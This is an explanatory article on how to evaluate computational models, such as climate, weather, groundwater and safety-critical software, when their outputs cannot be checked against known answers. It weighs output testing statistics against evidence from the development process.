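# Judging computational models whose outputs cannot be checked: development process versus output testing

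## When can a model's outputs not be checked?

A computational model is a computer program that represents part of the world, such as an atmosphere, a population or a bridge. People use models when experiments on the real thing would be slow, dangerous or impossible. Where possible, they judge a model by comparing its outputs with known answers or observations, which is called output testing. For many models, nobody can make that comparison, or nobody can make it in time for it to matter. An evaluator then has to judge the model by how it was developed, including who wrote it, what assumptions they made, who reviewed the code and what records they kept. This is called process-based assurance.

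In a hand-written simulation, people choose the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* describes a simulation in the narrow sense as a program that takes the state of a system at one moment, calculates the state at the next, and repeats. The rules may be equations from physics, as in a model of a storm, or instructions for individual agents, as in many models of social behaviour. The developers of a machine-learning model instead choose a general form with a very large number of adjustable values, and a training procedure sets those values so that the outputs fit a body of examples. Weather forecasting now uses both kinds of model. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has long run a physics-based system, and in February 2025 it put a machine-learning one, AIFS, into daily operation after training it on an archive of reconstructed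 past weather. A reviewer can check whether a line of the physics code matches a given equation, but cannot check the learned values in AIFS this way because they match no equation that anybody wrote down.

### Verification and validation

Engineers divide the checking of a model into verification and validation. Verification means checking that the program correctly carries out the intended equations or rules. Validation means checking that the model represents the real system well enough for its purpose. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines the terms similarly, and *Assessing climate model software quality* (Pipitone and Easterbrook, 2012) repeats the usual mnemonic that verification is checking that we are building the thing right, and validation is checking that we are building the right thing. A programmer who types a plus for a minus in the equation for heat loss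 has made a verification error. A modeller who leaves out ocean currents but codes everything else correctly may have a validation problem, depending on the model's purpose.

In practice, modellers sometimes choose their equations partly to cancel errors that the numerical method will introduce, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. It is then hard to judge whether the equations are right separately from whether the computer solves them correctly. The distinction between these two questions also doesn't match the one between process and output, because one can verify a program by reading its code or by running it on a special case with an exact solution.

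### Why the answer may be missing

Some outputs cannot be checked in time because they concern the distant future. A climate projection might give a 66% probability that global mean surface temperature will rise by between 2 and 5 degrees Celsius by 2100. Nobody can check that for decades, and the decisions that depend on it have to be made sooner. Even in 2100, the outcome would be only weak evidence of whether the stated probability was right, because a correct probability of 66% still means that the outcome falls outside the range about one time in three.

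Waiting does not make a projection checkable if its scenario never happens. Governments facing an epidemic, for example, want to know how many people would die without countermeasures so that they can decide which ones to take. Once they act, or people choose to stay at home, the epidemic takes a different course. A death toll far below the projected one is then compatible with both an excellent model and a terrible one. RealClimate's *model data comparison lesson 2* (2008), a climate science blog post, makes the same point about emissions scenarios: if humanity prevented the warming with mirrors in space, the earlier projection would be obsolete, and observations could neither verify nor falsify it. Modellers can later rerun the program with the measures that people actually took, which is a useful test, but it checks the answer to a related question rather than the original one. In other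 cases, the purpose of the model is to avoid the event altogether. Nuclear weapons laboratories use simulations to work out the effects of a modification because, as Kanewala and Bieman (2018) observe in *Testing Scientific Software*, they cannot field-test the weapons.

A third kind of model makes no prediction specific enough to compare with data. The economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation puts individuals from two groups on a chessboard, at most one to a square. Anyone with too few neighbours of their own group moves to a free square. Schelling found that mixed boards became fully segregated even when individuals had only a mild preference for their own group. The squares do not correspond to places in any real city, and the model produces no number that could be compared with a census. Real cities are often segregated, which is consistent with the model, but other mechanisms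 could produce the same pattern. Philosophers disagree about whether reproducing the pattern explains it or only offers a possible explanation.

Finally, a model's output may be impossible to check even when it describes something that exists now, because there is no independent answer to compare it with. This happens, for example, when a research group's program is the first means of working out a molecule's structure. Kanewala and Bieman reviewed 62 studies of how scientists test their software, and one of the recurring difficulties was testing programs written to find previously unknown answers. In *Examining random and designed tests to detect code mistakes in scientific software*, Kelly, Gray and Shao (2011) cite a coding mistake in software for analysing molecular structures that led to the retraction of five journal papers.

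These conditions can combine. A projection of the climate in 2100 under very high emissions is too far off to check, and emissions may well never get that high.

### The oracle problem

Software testers use the term "test oracle" for any independent source of the right answer against which they can compare an output. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker argued that testers often cannot tell whether an output is correct. Most writing on testing had taken for granted that they routinely can, which she called the oracle assumption. She counted a program as non-testable if no oracle exists or if finding the right answer would take extraordinary effort. The second condition is important in science, where finding the answer is often possible in principle but impractical. *Testing Computational Modelling Software* (Clark, 2023) treats the lack of an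 oracle, known as the oracle problem, as the fundamental obstacle for computational models, since they mostly simulate events that have not happened yet.

Scientists rarely have no oracle at all. More often they have one that is incomplete, with answers for only some of the inputs, or approximate, with answers only to within a wide margin. A program for fluid flow may have an exact solution to compare with for a straight pipe and nothing for the hull of a ship, and the hull is the reason somebody wrote the program. NASA's standard uses a broader word, "referent", for whatever one compares a simulation with. A referent can be data from the real system, but also theory, data from a similar system, or a more detailed simulation. With a similar system, one has to ask how similar it is; with a more detailed simulation, somebody has to vouch for that simulation too. (Testers have also devised checks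 on how the outputs of several runs should relate to one another, and these need no right answer.)

### The tolerance problem

An approximate oracle also creates what Hook (2009), in *Using Code Mutation to Study Code Faults in Scientific Software*, called the tolerance problem. Every scientific program contains error that its developers know about and accept, which comes from rounding, simplified physics, imprecise measurements, and dividing continuous equations into discrete steps. Hook calls this acknowledged error. Unacknowledged error comes from mistakes. The tester sees only the total error, and has to allow for the acknowledged part before treating the rest as a sign of a mistake.

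Suppose a program calculates the load at which a beam will buckle. Experiments have put the true value at 100 units, and the developers know that their approximations can throw the output off by up to 5% either way. A correct program may print anything from 95 to 105, so the tester must accept any output in that range. A bug that raises every output by 2% can therefore pass the test. If the correct code would have given 101, the faulty code gives about 103, which is still accepted. The tester can detect the bug only when the correct output would have been above about 102.9, because the extra 2% then raises it past 105. If correct outputs are spread evenly over the permitted range, that happens about one time in five.

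More tests can help if the acknowledged error varies independently from one test to the next. Ten tests would then expose this bug about nine times in ten. But if the error leans the same way every time, as it might with a crude treatment of friction, passing ten tests is little better evidence than passing one. Kelly, Gray and Shao mention a worse case, in which researchers wrongly altered their scientific model to compensate for a coding mistake they had not found. The output then agrees with the data because two errors cancel, and the agreement may well disappear when the program is used under new conditions.

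Hook tried to measure how much this matters by planting faults in eight small numerical routines and using 1,155 tests to see how easily testing would reveal them. He found that an oracle with an uncertainty above roughly 80% of the expected output was of questionable value, while a small number of well-chosen tests could be enough to show that a code was faulty. Kelly, Gray and Shao confirmed his results on the effect of tolerance. They advise scientists to look for coding mistakes before testing the science, and to look for them one module at a time, where fewer other errors can hide them. That seems sensible, but small routines are an easy case. The climate modelling software in Kanewala and Bieman's review had 400,000 lines of code and parts that interact.

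Pipitone and Easterbrook conclude from the oracle and tolerance problems that comparing outputs with expected values is not enough to judge whether a scientific program is correct. The comparison can still show that a program is wrong. If the tolerance is 5% and the output is off by 40%, the program has failed, however it was developed.

### Weather forecasts and climate projections

Whether outputs can be checked is a matter of degree, and weather and climate models are the standard illustration because they share so much physics. AIFS produces forecasts four times a day, for up to 15 days ahead, so each can be compared with the actual weather within about two weeks. *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* notes that ECMWF continually monitors the accuracy of its operational forecasts and publishes the statistics. (Meteorologists call this scoring "verification", although in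 the vocabulary above it belongs to validation.) From August 2025 to February 2026, ECMWF scored its physics-based and machine-learning systems on the same measure of error for temperatures near the ground, and the scoring was unaffected by the fact that the two have almost nothing in common internally.

A climate projection has no such stream of outcomes to be checked against, but it may come from much the same program as a weather forecast. The *Unified Model* of the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, uses the same dynamical core (the part that solves the equations for the motion of the air) for forecasts of a few days and for runs of hundreds of years. Where possible, it also uses the same simplified treatments of processes too small for its grid, such as cloud formation. Part of the forecast model's test record therefore applies to the climate model too. If the treatment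 of clouds produces errors within three days, forecasters will notice, and climate modellers can learn from them. The Met Office's *Seamless model assessment* team uses shorter runs in this way to understand biases in climate models.

It is harder to say how far success at weather forecasting supports trust in a climate model. Ice sheets and the deep ocean barely change in five days, so a model could represent them badly and still forecast the week's weather well. Forecasters also start each run from new observations, whereas a climate run continues for decades without these corrections, so a small persistent error in the energy balance can build up. Seasonal forecasts fall between the two, and ECMWF (2025) scores them as well, but each year provides only one winter to score them on.

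Models outside the earth sciences also differ in how far their outputs can be checked. Law (2019), in *How to Build Valid and Credible Simulation Models*, contrasts a model of a neighbourhood bank, which an analyst can validate by watching the bank, with a model of a naval weapons system's effectiveness in 2035. Law considers complete validation of the naval model virtually impossible, since nobody knows where the battle will take place or what weapons the enemy will have.

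### Fitness for purpose

What counts as checking a model also depends on what the model is for. Fitness for purpose means being good enough for a stated use, rather than true or accurate in general. The philosopher of science Wendy Parker has developed this idea into an account of model evaluation, and *Model Evaluation* (Parker 2024) discusses it alongside rival notions of quality, such as accurate and comprehensive representation. On this account, a model is fit for purpose if particular users, working by a particular method in particular circumstances, are likely to achieve their goal with it. For example, a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level that a hurricane brings, is fit for forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center if, used in their normal way, it very probably lets them correctly predict whether the water will pass a danger mark within 48 hours. The same model might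 be useless for deciding how high to build a sea wall meant to last a century, and the forecasters could not use a more accurate model that took a week to run.

When a model's outputs cannot be checked, its past success counts only as far as the old use resembles the new one. Evaluators can sometimes judge the model against an easier purpose. For example, if they cannot show that a climate model predicts what will happen, they can ask whether it reveals what could happen. Occasionally, knowing how a model was built is enough to rule it out without any test. A climate model that treats the ocean as a motionless slab, for instance, cannot show how ocean currents will respond to warming. Showing that a model is fit for its purpose is much harder. Evaluators of a Rhine delta model, meant for comparing water policies up to the end of this century, could not test its long-term predictions directly.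 They looked at its design, compared parts of it with past water levels, and asked experts and local stakeholders whether it responded plausibly to changes in the dikes. They judged it fit for purpose but did not explain why those checks together were enough.

An evaluator in that position may hold several kinds of process evidence:

- a written statement of the assumptions and data sources, ideally one that experts have gone through point by point before any programming began, as Law recommends;
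- the code, its history of changes, and records of who reviewed them;
- the defect density, meaning the number of faults found or fixed per thousand lines of code;
- evidence of reproducibility, meaning that the same code and data give the same results again;
- for a machine-learning model, records of the training data and the training procedure;
- the qualifications of the developers, and the rules about who may approve a change.

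There may be output evidence as well, even when the output that matters most is out of reach:

- hindcasts, which are runs over a past period compared with what observers recorded then;
- results for single components, or for special cases with exact solutions;
- sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the outputs change when inputs or assumptions vary;
- model intercomparison, in which several models run the same scenario;
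- for a machine-learning model, its error on a held-out test set (data kept out of training) or its score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule);
- the opinion of experts that the results look reasonable, which modellers call face validity.

Some items belong in both lists. A log of the developers' own tests, for example, records how they worked and also contains outputs. Law warns about a different kind of evidence, which makes a model credible to the decision-maker. The developers' reputation and an impressive 3-D animation both do this, but the model behind the animation may still rest on wrong assumptions that don't show on the screen.

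## How much can output testing prove?

In the best case for output testing, testers run a program many times on realistic inputs, compare every output with a reliable oracle, and find no errors. Even then, they have tried only some of the inputs users might enter, so they can conclude at most that failures are rare. The number of runs determines how low a failure rate they can claim.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

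Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. One run succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n runs in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.001, a hundred runs will all succeed about 90% of the time, so a hundred clean runs are poor evidence that the program is any better than that. A thousand runs will all succeed 37% of the time, and 3,000 runs only 5% of the time. A tester who accepts only programs that pass 3,000 runs without a failure will therefore accept a program with a p of 0.001 or worse at most one time in twenty. This is what it means to have 95% confidence that p is below 0.001. (It doesn't mean that this particular program has a 95% chance of being that good, which also depends on how likely it was to be good before the test.)

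For small p, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np), which falls to 0.05 when np is about 3. The tester therefore needs about 3/p runs without a failure for 95% confidence, and about 4.6/p for 99%. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates these numbers for engineers who assess safety software. If p is 0.001, a tester who decides beforehand to tolerate one failure needs about 4,700 runs for 95% confidence instead of 3,000. If the developers then repair the fault that caused the failure, they have a new program, and the repair may have introduced another fault.

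Three thousand runs are often feasible. A program that takes one second per run will finish them in under an hour, but a simulation that takes a day per run would need more than eight years on one machine, or a month on a hundred machines.

The same reasoning applies to hours of operation for a program that runs continuously. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of t hours without failure is e^(−λt), so testers need about 3/λ failure-free hours to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than λ. To show that the rate is below one in a billion per hour, they would need 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite one in a billion per hour as the usual limit for catastrophic failures in civil airliners, although the rule exempted software faults.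 They did not think the limit excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

### When the arithmetic applies

Test inputs must come up as often as they would in actual use. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, make this part of the definition of statistical testing. Developers mostly test to find faults, not to measure how often users will meet them, a distinction that Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues draw. They therefore pick awkward inputs, which is sensible but gives no estimate of the failure rate in normal use. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches on a hidden maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the old use but sometimes occurs in the new one, the old record will be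 badly misleading. The change in use is often larger for scientific models, as when researchers test a program on straight pipes and then use it for a ship's hull.

The runs also have to be independent. Three thousand runs that differ only in the last decimal place of one input provide little more evidence than a single run. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) describes a client who has logs of 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system and wants to claim fewer than one failure per 10 million hours. The total is more than enough, but an operating system carries information from one moment to the next, so its hours are not separate trials. Ladkin suggests counting each session from start-up to shutdown as one trial, but then objects that the exact inputs of a session will almost never recur. This objection seems too strict, since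 two samples from the same distribution need not contain the same items. The client still has to give a reason to think that future sessions will resemble past ones. Some protection systems in nuclear plants are easier to assess because they return to the same initial state after every use.

Finally, the oracle has to detect every failure. If it detects only a fraction d of them, a run looks clean with probability 1 − dp, and the tester needs about 3/(dp) apparently clean runs. The oracle for the buckling beam in the previous section would have caught a 2% error about one time in five. At that detection rate, the tester would need 15,000 runs instead of 3,000, assuming the oracle misses failures at random. If the oracle is another program with the same fault, more runs will not reveal that fault.

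### Why very high reliability is out of reach

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), at NASA's Langley Research Center, examined whether testers might avoid waiting 340,000 years by running many copies at once, extrapolating from the bugs already found, or adding backup programs. Their target was a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. With 10,000 copies running, testers would still wait 114 years on average to see one failure, and they can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

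Extrapolation relies on programs usually failing less often as their developers remove bugs. In Butler and Finelli's example program, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but at ten inputs per second, finding the 23rd bug would take more than 300,000 years. The bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and fixing them reduces the failure rate less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

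Backup programs would make a system much more reliable if they failed independently. Suppose three teams each write a version that fails once in a million runs, and the system takes a majority vote. Two or more versions would fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers tend to go wrong on the same ones. For a very reliable system, measuring how often the versions fail together takes as long as testing the whole system directly. For example, if joint failures occur once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably show none.

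Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives only one input a day and testers can try each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to about 16 months. They thought this would rarely help, because systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and somebody has to check each answer.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by calculating how confident an observer should be in a program that has not yet failed. If the observer starts with no idea of the failure rate (in a particular mathematical sense), then after t₀ hours without failure, the chance of at least t more is t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give an even chance of another thousand, and about a 0.1% chance of another million. To have an even chance of running another billion hours without failure, the program must already have done so for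 a billion.

An observer who already trusts the program can conclude more. In a simple case of their formula, if earlier evidence is worth b hours of failure-free operation and the program then passes t₀ hours of testing, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failure is (b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t). Suppose the observer tests for 1,000 hours, sees no failures, and wants an even chance of a million more hours without one. Then b must be 999,000, so nearly all of the confidence has to come from something other than the test. Evidence about the development process might supply it, but whether that evidence is strong enough is a separate question.

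In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their basic message still held after twenty years. Cheaper computers had allowed much longer simulated tests, which made the trustworthiness of the oracle and the testing equipment a more important source of doubt. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected the common misreading that nobody could show reliability beyond a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had meant only that each kind of evidence has some limit, which depends on the system and on how much testing is practical.

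### Can anyone prove a model of nature?

So far, failure has meant that a program gives a wrong answer to a well-defined question. A scientific model also has to be right about the world. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that nobody can show a model of a natural system to be true. (They use "verification" to mean showing that something is true, which is much more than engineers usually mean by it.) A mathematical proof is possible because it is a closed system, with everything relevant in the premises, whereas natural systems are open. A groundwater model, for example, needs values for how easily water moves through the rock everywhere in a region. Modellers measure this in a limited number of places, usually at a much smaller scale than the model's grid, and fill in the rest with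 assumptions.

If a model disagrees with observations, something in it is wrong, although it may be hard to tell what. If it agrees, a different model might have agreed equally well. Suppose one model of an aquifer has twice as much rain soaking in as another, and rock that lets water through twice as easily. Both can predict the same steady water levels in every well, so no amount of data on those levels can show which is right. But water flows twice as fast in the first model, so a pollutant would reach the drinking supply in half the time.

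Oreskes and colleagues conclude that observations can confirm a model, that is, make it more probable, but never prove it. Confirmation is stronger when the successful tests are more numerous and more varied. As they acknowledge, the same is true of every scientific hypothesis. Their argument is therefore a good reason not to call a model "validated" as though the matter were closed, but it doesn't help anyone decide which models to trust.

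Other modellers replied that they had never needed their models to be true. The ecological modeller Rykiel (1996) noted that some writers in his field called validation essential while others called it impossible. One way to resolve this disagreement is to ask only that a model be fit for its purpose, as Parker does. Oreskes and colleagues had already responded to a version of this idea in work on Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada. Davis and co-workers held that a model there only had to be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues answered that this leaves open whether the regulations themselves are adequate.

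Confirming that a model is adequate for its purpose is enough when someone can observe whether it succeeds. People can come to trust a model that forecasts next year's well levels after its forecasts have been right for several years. But a waste-site model is meant to predict the distant future, which nobody can observe now, even if the standard is adequacy rather than truth. The two groups also disagreed about whether to test a model outside the conditions that the regulations cover. Davis and co-workers thought this was wasteful and likely to eliminate models that were good enough. Oreskes and colleagues thought that success in varied conditions supports the ideas behind a model. Oreskes and colleagues have the stronger argument when the conditions of interest cannot be observed, because only tests in other conditions can then reveal a model's failures.

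### Tuning and hindcasts

Modellers who cannot wait to check a model's predictions can run it over a past period instead, which is called a hindcast. But they already know what happened and may have adjusted the model to match it. This adjustment, called tuning or calibration, is often unavoidable because no one can measure every quantity a model needs.

A simple climate model shows why matching past data is weaker evidence when the model was tuned to that data. Let warming equal a sensitivity s multiplied by the net heating. Net heating is the heating from greenhouse gases minus the cooling from particles of pollution. Suppose greenhouse heating so far is 2.5 watts per square metre, observed warming is 1°C, and nobody knows the cooling precisely. A modeller who assumes a cooling of 0.5 will set s to 0.5, because 0.5 × 2.0 = 1. Another who assumes a cooling of 1.25 will set s to 0.8, because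 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Both models match the observed warming exactly, but if greenhouse heating later doubles to 5 and the pollution disappears, the first gives 2.5°C of warming and the second gives 4°C.

A successful test is good evidence for a model to the extent that a bad model would probably have failed it. A bad model that had been tuned to the test data would probably pass too. A hindcast is still evidence for a tuned model if it reproduces quantities that the modellers did not tune to, and evidence against the model if it fails despite the tuning.

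Some hydrologists try to keep testing separate from tuning by tuning a model to one part of the record and testing it on the rest, as machine-learning developers do with held-out test sets. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the model usually does badly on the second part, so the modellers adjust it again, and the test data become part of the tuning. They also cite a small review, of five studies, that compared earlier groundwater forecasts with what later happened. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, in some cases because the modellers had tuned them to records too short to show the range of natural conditions.

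### Scoring old climate projections

Some climate projections are now old enough to compare with temperatures measured after they were published, which the modellers could not have tuned their models to match. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compares 17 projections of global mean surface temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with observations from each one's publication to 2017 or to the end of the projection. It leaves an eighteenth, from 2007, out of the main count because ten years was too short to separate the warming trend from natural variation.

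Hausfather and colleagues called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed warming trends included zero. Ten of the 17 projections passed, four had too much warming, and three had too little. But this test depends on both the climate physics and the guesses about future emissions, so they also compared the warming per unit of forcing (the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other human influences). They multiplied this ratio by 3.7 watts per square metre, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, to express it as a temperature. On this measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

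The best-known case is the middle scenario of three that James Hansen's group at NASA published in 1988, which the group called perhaps the most plausible. It overestimated the warming up to 2017 by about 54%. Its forcing had also grown 27% faster than the real forcing, mainly because the group expected more methane and halocarbons (a family of industrial gases). Correcting for the forcing, by dividing 1.54 by 1.27, leaves an overestimate of roughly 20%, which is within the uncertainty. The uncorrected gap has since narrowed to about 26%. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, gives a trend since 1984 of 0.29°C per decade for this scenario and 0.23°C for observations.

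Hausfather and colleagues applied the correction to every projection, which should ease suspicion about a change made afterwards that raised the score from 10 to 14. It also showed that one success was partly luck. A 1970 projection by Mitchell matched the observed temperatures very well, but it contained two errors that nearly cancelled. It left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low, and ignored the time the ocean takes to warm, which made the response too strong. The projection failed once the researchers compared warming with forcing. The correction works less well when a scenario differs greatly from what happened, as in Hansen's lowest one, where forcing stopped growing after 2000.

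These results are much better evidence than a hindcast, although they amount to fewer than 17 separate tests, because three of the projections came from Hansen's 1988 model and two from a 1981 paper. All 17 are projections of global average temperature, so they are little evidence of how well the models predict rainfall or regional climate. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change, and the average was 0.69. A prediction of no change is easy to beat today, but it was less easy to beat in the early 1970s, when many people thought the world had been cooling for decades.

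The models that have now passed this test are obsolete, and governments use newer ones. RealClimate (2019) argued that the old successes should raise confidence in current models. That is reasonable where old and new models share the same basic physics, but it doesn't guarantee that each new model will do as well. In Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* (December 2025), Hausfather examined three later generations of models, run around 2004, 2011 and 2020. The average of the oldest generation matched the observed warming since 1970 almost exactly. The middle one warmed about 10% too fast and the newest about 23% too fast, because some of its models respond very strongly to carbon dioxide. The newest models did worse even though much of this comparison is a hindcast, meaning their developers already knew most of the observed temperatures.

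The ranking changes over a shorter period. From 2011 to 2025 the world warmed by about 0.4°C per decade, faster than nearly all runs of the two older generations and close to the average of the newest. Hausfather thought natural variation probably explained part of this, since the period began with a cool La Niña year and ended soon after a warm El Niño. He expected it would take a few more years of observations to find out how much of the faster warming would last.

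## Why would a good development process be evidence of a good model?

Suppose a research group has written a groundwater model for a nuclear waste site, and nobody will be able to check its predictions for centuries. An evaluator visits and finds that a second programmer reviewed every change to the code, that each module has its own tests, and that the group wrote down its assumptions and its reasons for them. Most people would trust this model more than one that a student wrote alone in a hurry. Their reasoning is roughly:

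1. The group followed this process.
2. Programs developed by this process are usually sound.
3. So this program is probably sound.

The evaluator can check the first premise by reading the change log and talking to the programmers, but the second is much harder to check.

### The track record behind the argument

The claim that a good process usually produces a good model is about frequency, so it needs a count. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) suggests asking how many similar programs the same company has produced, and how many of those were free of defects. To answer, somebody must have compared the earlier programs' outputs with the right answers, or used the programs for long enough that failures would have shown up. Process evidence therefore depends on the outputs of earlier programs having been checked. A weather centre can supply such a record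 because it scores its forecasts every day, but a group that has only modelled waste sites cannot, however careful its reviewers are.

The record also has to be long. The previous section's rule for clean test runs applies to whole programs too, so an evaluator needs about 300 earlier programs without a fault to be 95% confident that the process produces a faulty one less than 1% of the time. Twenty faultless programs would only show that the proportion of faulty ones is below about 14%. Bertolino and Strigini thought that most companies had written too few programs, and that the old ones were too unlike the new one, to support a strong claim. Nobody was collecting the statistics in the cases where the argument might have worked. Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, found a similar shortage of data eleven years later. Some companies could predict defect rates within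 a family of products from their own history, but data covering the whole industry barely existed. He contrasts this with cars, where US regulators keep records of every fatal accident, which researchers can use to relate risk to design.

Even a long record of earlier products is ambiguous evidence. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) point out that nobody can be certain an earlier product had no faults, only that it survived scrutiny and ran for years without visible trouble. They suggest assuming that its failure probability is probably either zero or very close to it, which is enough for some predictions. The record also may not apply to the new product, which may be ten times larger or built after the best programmer left.

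An evaluator can instead look at the record of a single checking step. Suppose a certain kind of review catches 90% of faults, and programs of this type contain an average of two faults before review. An average of 0.2 faults will remain, and if faults occur independently, about 82% of the reviewed programs will have none. But if the programs start with an average of 50 faults, an average of five will remain, and fewer than 1% of the programs will have none. These figures are easier to collect because many different programs go through the same kind of review, but finding out how many faults the review missed still requires testing or long use.

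The second premise needs statistical support. Having a second person check the work is a good reason to expect fewer faults, but it doesn't tell anyone how many are left or how much they matter. Strigini and Povyakalo say there is no scientific basis for claiming that a particular set of precautions will bring the failure rate below a particular threshold. Even knowing the number of faults wouldn't be enough, since a fault may spoil every run or have no effect for thousands of years.

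### Combining process evidence with clean runs

Process evidence connects more easily to the claim that a program has no faults at all, because a program without faults never fails, however long it runs. Let q be the probability that the program is free of faults, and p the probability that it fails on any given run if it isn't. With probability q, all n runs succeed. With probability 1 − q the program has a fault, and it then gets through n independent runs with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of n clean runs is therefore

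q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^n.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) uses this formula to explain how checking code and documents can support a claim about failures in operation.

If p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance that a faulty model produces only clean runs, (1 − p)^n, is about 0.37. If the evaluator's process evidence justifies a q of 0.90 that the model is fault-free, the overall chance of 1,000 clean runs is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.37, or about 0.937. After seeing those runs, the evaluator should raise q to 0.90/0.937, or about 0.96. An evaluator who starts at 0.50 should end at about 0.73, and would need about 2,200 clean runs in total to reach 0.90. In this example, the better process evidence is therefore equivalent to about 2,200 clean runs.

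As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the chance of survival never falls below q. This lower bound is most useful for systems that must work a very large number of times. Bertolino and Strigini consider an airliner type that makes 3.6 million flights over its lifetime. If its software fails once in ten million flights, the chance of no failure over that lifetime is only about 70%, and testers would need about 30 million flights without a failure to establish even that failure rate. A 90% probability that the software has no dangerous faults gives at least a 90% chance of no such failure. The emergency shutdown system of a nuclear plant might have to act only 60 times in 30 years. A failure rate of one in a thousand then gives a 94% chance of no failure, and testers can establish that rate directly.

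In practice nobody knows p, so Strigini and Povyakalo use the value that gives the most pessimistic prediction. That value is somewhere between 0 and 1, because a fault with p close to 1 would have shown up in the first few runs, and one with p close to 0 would hardly ever cause a failure. Suppose a fleet of cars has driven for a year without a failure of some safety system, and q was 0.5 beforehand. Even with the worst value of p, the chance of another year without failure is above 80%, and with a q of 0.9 it is above 95%. An observer with no prior idea of the failure rate, like the one in Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, would put that chance at only 50%.

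Rushby and colleagues think the certification of airliner software works this way, although nobody states it like that. The industry's standard, DO-178C, sets 26 objectives for the least critical of four levels of software and 71 for the most critical. Assessors don't expect to find faults while checking these objectives, and finding one would cast doubt on the whole development, so the purpose of the extra objectives must be to add confidence. That confidence, together with perhaps a thousand test flights, might be enough to predict six safe months for a small fleet. Six safe months would then support a prediction for a larger fleet over the next six, and so on. Rushby and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis and proposed asking certifiers what values of q they would assign. The argument relies on aircraft flying every day and failures being noticed. The waste-site model gets no such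 feedback, so its evaluator can't use early results to support later predictions.

A high q also doesn't limit how badly the program might fail if it does have a fault. Bertolino and Strigini give two examples of systems developed for very high reliability. The Space Shuttle's software was first delivered with a bug that caused a synchronisation error in more than one start-up in a hundred, and the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission. A little realistic testing is very informative about faults like these. If p is 0.01, 1,000 clean runs raise q from 0.90 to above 0.9999, but they hardly change q if p is one in a million.

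A starting q of 0.90 would be absurd for most scientific models. Bertolino and Strigini consider such a figure plausible for a program of a few lines that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or for a narrow claim backed by a mathematical proof, such as that a program never locks up. A climate model with hundreds of thousands of lines almost certainly contains faults. If q is 0.01 and p is 0.001, then 1,000 clean runs raise q to less than 0.03. The evaluator therefore has to make a weaker claim, such as that the program has no fault large enough to matter for its purpose. Strigini and Povyakalo do something similar for safety software by counting only faults that could cause a dangerous failure. The track record must then also be about faults that matter, so a general record of tidy code is less relevant.

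### Correct code and a wrong theory

In all these calculations, q concerns only the code. If the equations are wrong, every run may give a misleading answer even if q is 1.

The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes a landing accident at Warsaw in 1993. The designers of the Airbus A320 wanted to stop pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, so the software blocked it unless both landing gears were under compression. On a wet runway in heavy wind, the aircraft slid on a film of water for nine seconds before reverse thrust came on, and it ran off the end of the runway. The software met its specification, but the designers had wrongly assumed that an aircraft without compression on both gears must be in the air. According to Jackson, a study of fatal accidents attributed to software found that coding errors were cited as a cause only 3% of the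 time, and that problems with requirements and usability were much more common. The figure may be low because programmers in these industries are already careful, so it doesn't show that careful coding is a waste.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 90% chance that an unchecked model's code has no important faults, and a 60% chance that its theory is good enough for the purpose. If these are independent, the chance that both are right is 54%, and perfect code would raise it only to 60%.

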